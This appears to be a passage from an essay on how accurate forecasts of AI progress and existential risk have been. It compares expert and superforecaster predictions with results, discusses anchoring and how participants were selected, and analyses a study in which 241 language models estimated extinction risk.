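The answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across that question and three others about tests of language models, experts had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

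This counts only slightly in the experts' favour. Anyone who expected language models to improve quickly would have done better on all four questions, so the four amount to little more than one observation. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts did worse on green technology because they were more optimistic, which improves forecasts only when a technology does well. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50.

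Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. This supports the sceptics' general outlook, but only for ordinary years, because a rule that assumes no change would work very well until a singularity and then fail completely.

People who expect HLMI soon have not proved better forecasters either. Epoch AI analysed the predictions that 421 people made for 2025 in a survey by the website AI Digest, and found that those who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Half of the respondents expected it by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad result. Their median forecasts were close on most tests of AI ability, but less accurate on revenue and public opinion. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to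 reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6 per cent did.

### From months to decades

In the tournament, the people who forecast the next three years best did not agree about the next eighty. The correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk was close to zero, so nobody can use the accuracy scores to decide whether 3 per cent or 0.38 per cent is the better estimate.

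Each year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the sceptics are right, and a catastrophe might leave nobody to check the forecasts. Suppose someone in 2023 thought the worried group's 20 per cent and the sceptics' 0.12 per cent equally likely to be right, and spread each risk evenly over the years to 2100. Even if the worried group were right, there would be a 97 per cent chance of ten years without a catastrophe. After ten such years, that person should still give the worried group a 49 per cent chance of being right, down from 50.

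Intermediate events are more informative. For one tournament question, experts gave a 9 per cent chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1 per cent. If he does, the superforecasters will have been badly wrong about timing. They could still be right about extinction, because the 22 forecasters agreed that powerful AI was coming but disagreed about what it would do.

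Even if the experts agreed completely, their forecasts would still be very uncertain. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the variation in their forecasts, and the rest is each expert's own uncertainty. Someone who adopts an expert's best guess but ignores the expert's doubts will be more confident than the expert is.

### Anchoring and who answers

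People who have no firm view of a number tend to stay close to one they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. The college graduates in the experiment mentioned earlier gave a median estimate of 5 per cent in one version of the question and one in 15 million in the version with examples of rare events.

Experts may be less suggestible, but the tournament gave its participants seven earlier estimates of the danger from AI, four of which were exactly 5 per cent. One participant, whose own estimate was 22 per cent, suspected that others had treated 10 per cent as the most alarming answer a sensible person could give. Anchoring could therefore have pulled the experts' estimate of 3 per cent up or down. Anchoring alone can't explain the gap between the experts and the superforecasters, because both groups read the same list.

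The choice of participants may explain more of the disagreement. Of the tournament's experts, 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. People often join that movement because they worry about such risks, and some then become experts on them. These people have real expertise, but they may have been worried before they acquired it. Superforecasters have their own bias, because they earned the title mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics, where predicting little change is usually right.

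The safety leaders are a more extreme case. One reader of their survey objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had circulated essays arguing for some of those ideas before the meeting. An organiser replied that many attendees probably answered the survey before reading the essays, and agreed that the effect was real but thought it was smaller than the reader implied.

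### What 241 language models answered

On 6 November 2026 Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk 2026) reports a median answer of 10 per cent, with nine in ten models between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Answers from the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023 varied more, with the middle 90 per cent between 0 and 70 per cent. Most of the models' answers (88 per cent) gave loss of control over AI as the cause.

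The models' close agreement would be strong evidence if their estimates were independent, because errors in independent estimates tend to cancel out. This is why the median of the tournament's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's. Given how little the models differ, the average of 241 independent and unbiased estimates would lie within about 0.6 percentage points of the truth. Such precision about this risk is not credible, so the estimates are probably not both independent and unbiased.

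Developers train the models on much of the same text, including news reports and surveys that give figures of 5 and 10 per cent, so the models' answers are not independent. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18 per cent of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are probably an average of what people have written, modified by later training. Someone who gets similar answers from five chatbots has therefore learned little more than from the first, and may think that human experts agree.

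Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain as repetition. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7 per cent for the cheapest to 13 per cent for the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer gave nearly the same best estimate but a higher maximum. The more capable models' estimates might reflect a better understanding of the danger, or just greater exposure to what worried people write. To find out, Kauk suggests testing whether models trained without the published figures still give similar estimates.

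Human experts also read one another's estimates, so they may share mistakes. The 1,321 researchers' average of 16.2 per cent has a margin of error of little more than one percentage point, but that margin applies only to what researchers of this kind believe. Surveying ten thousand more of them would narrow the margin without correcting a shared mistake. Both groups in the tournament erred in the same direction on all four AI results, so such mistakes are possible, and nobody knows whether the next one will make the danger look too large or too small.
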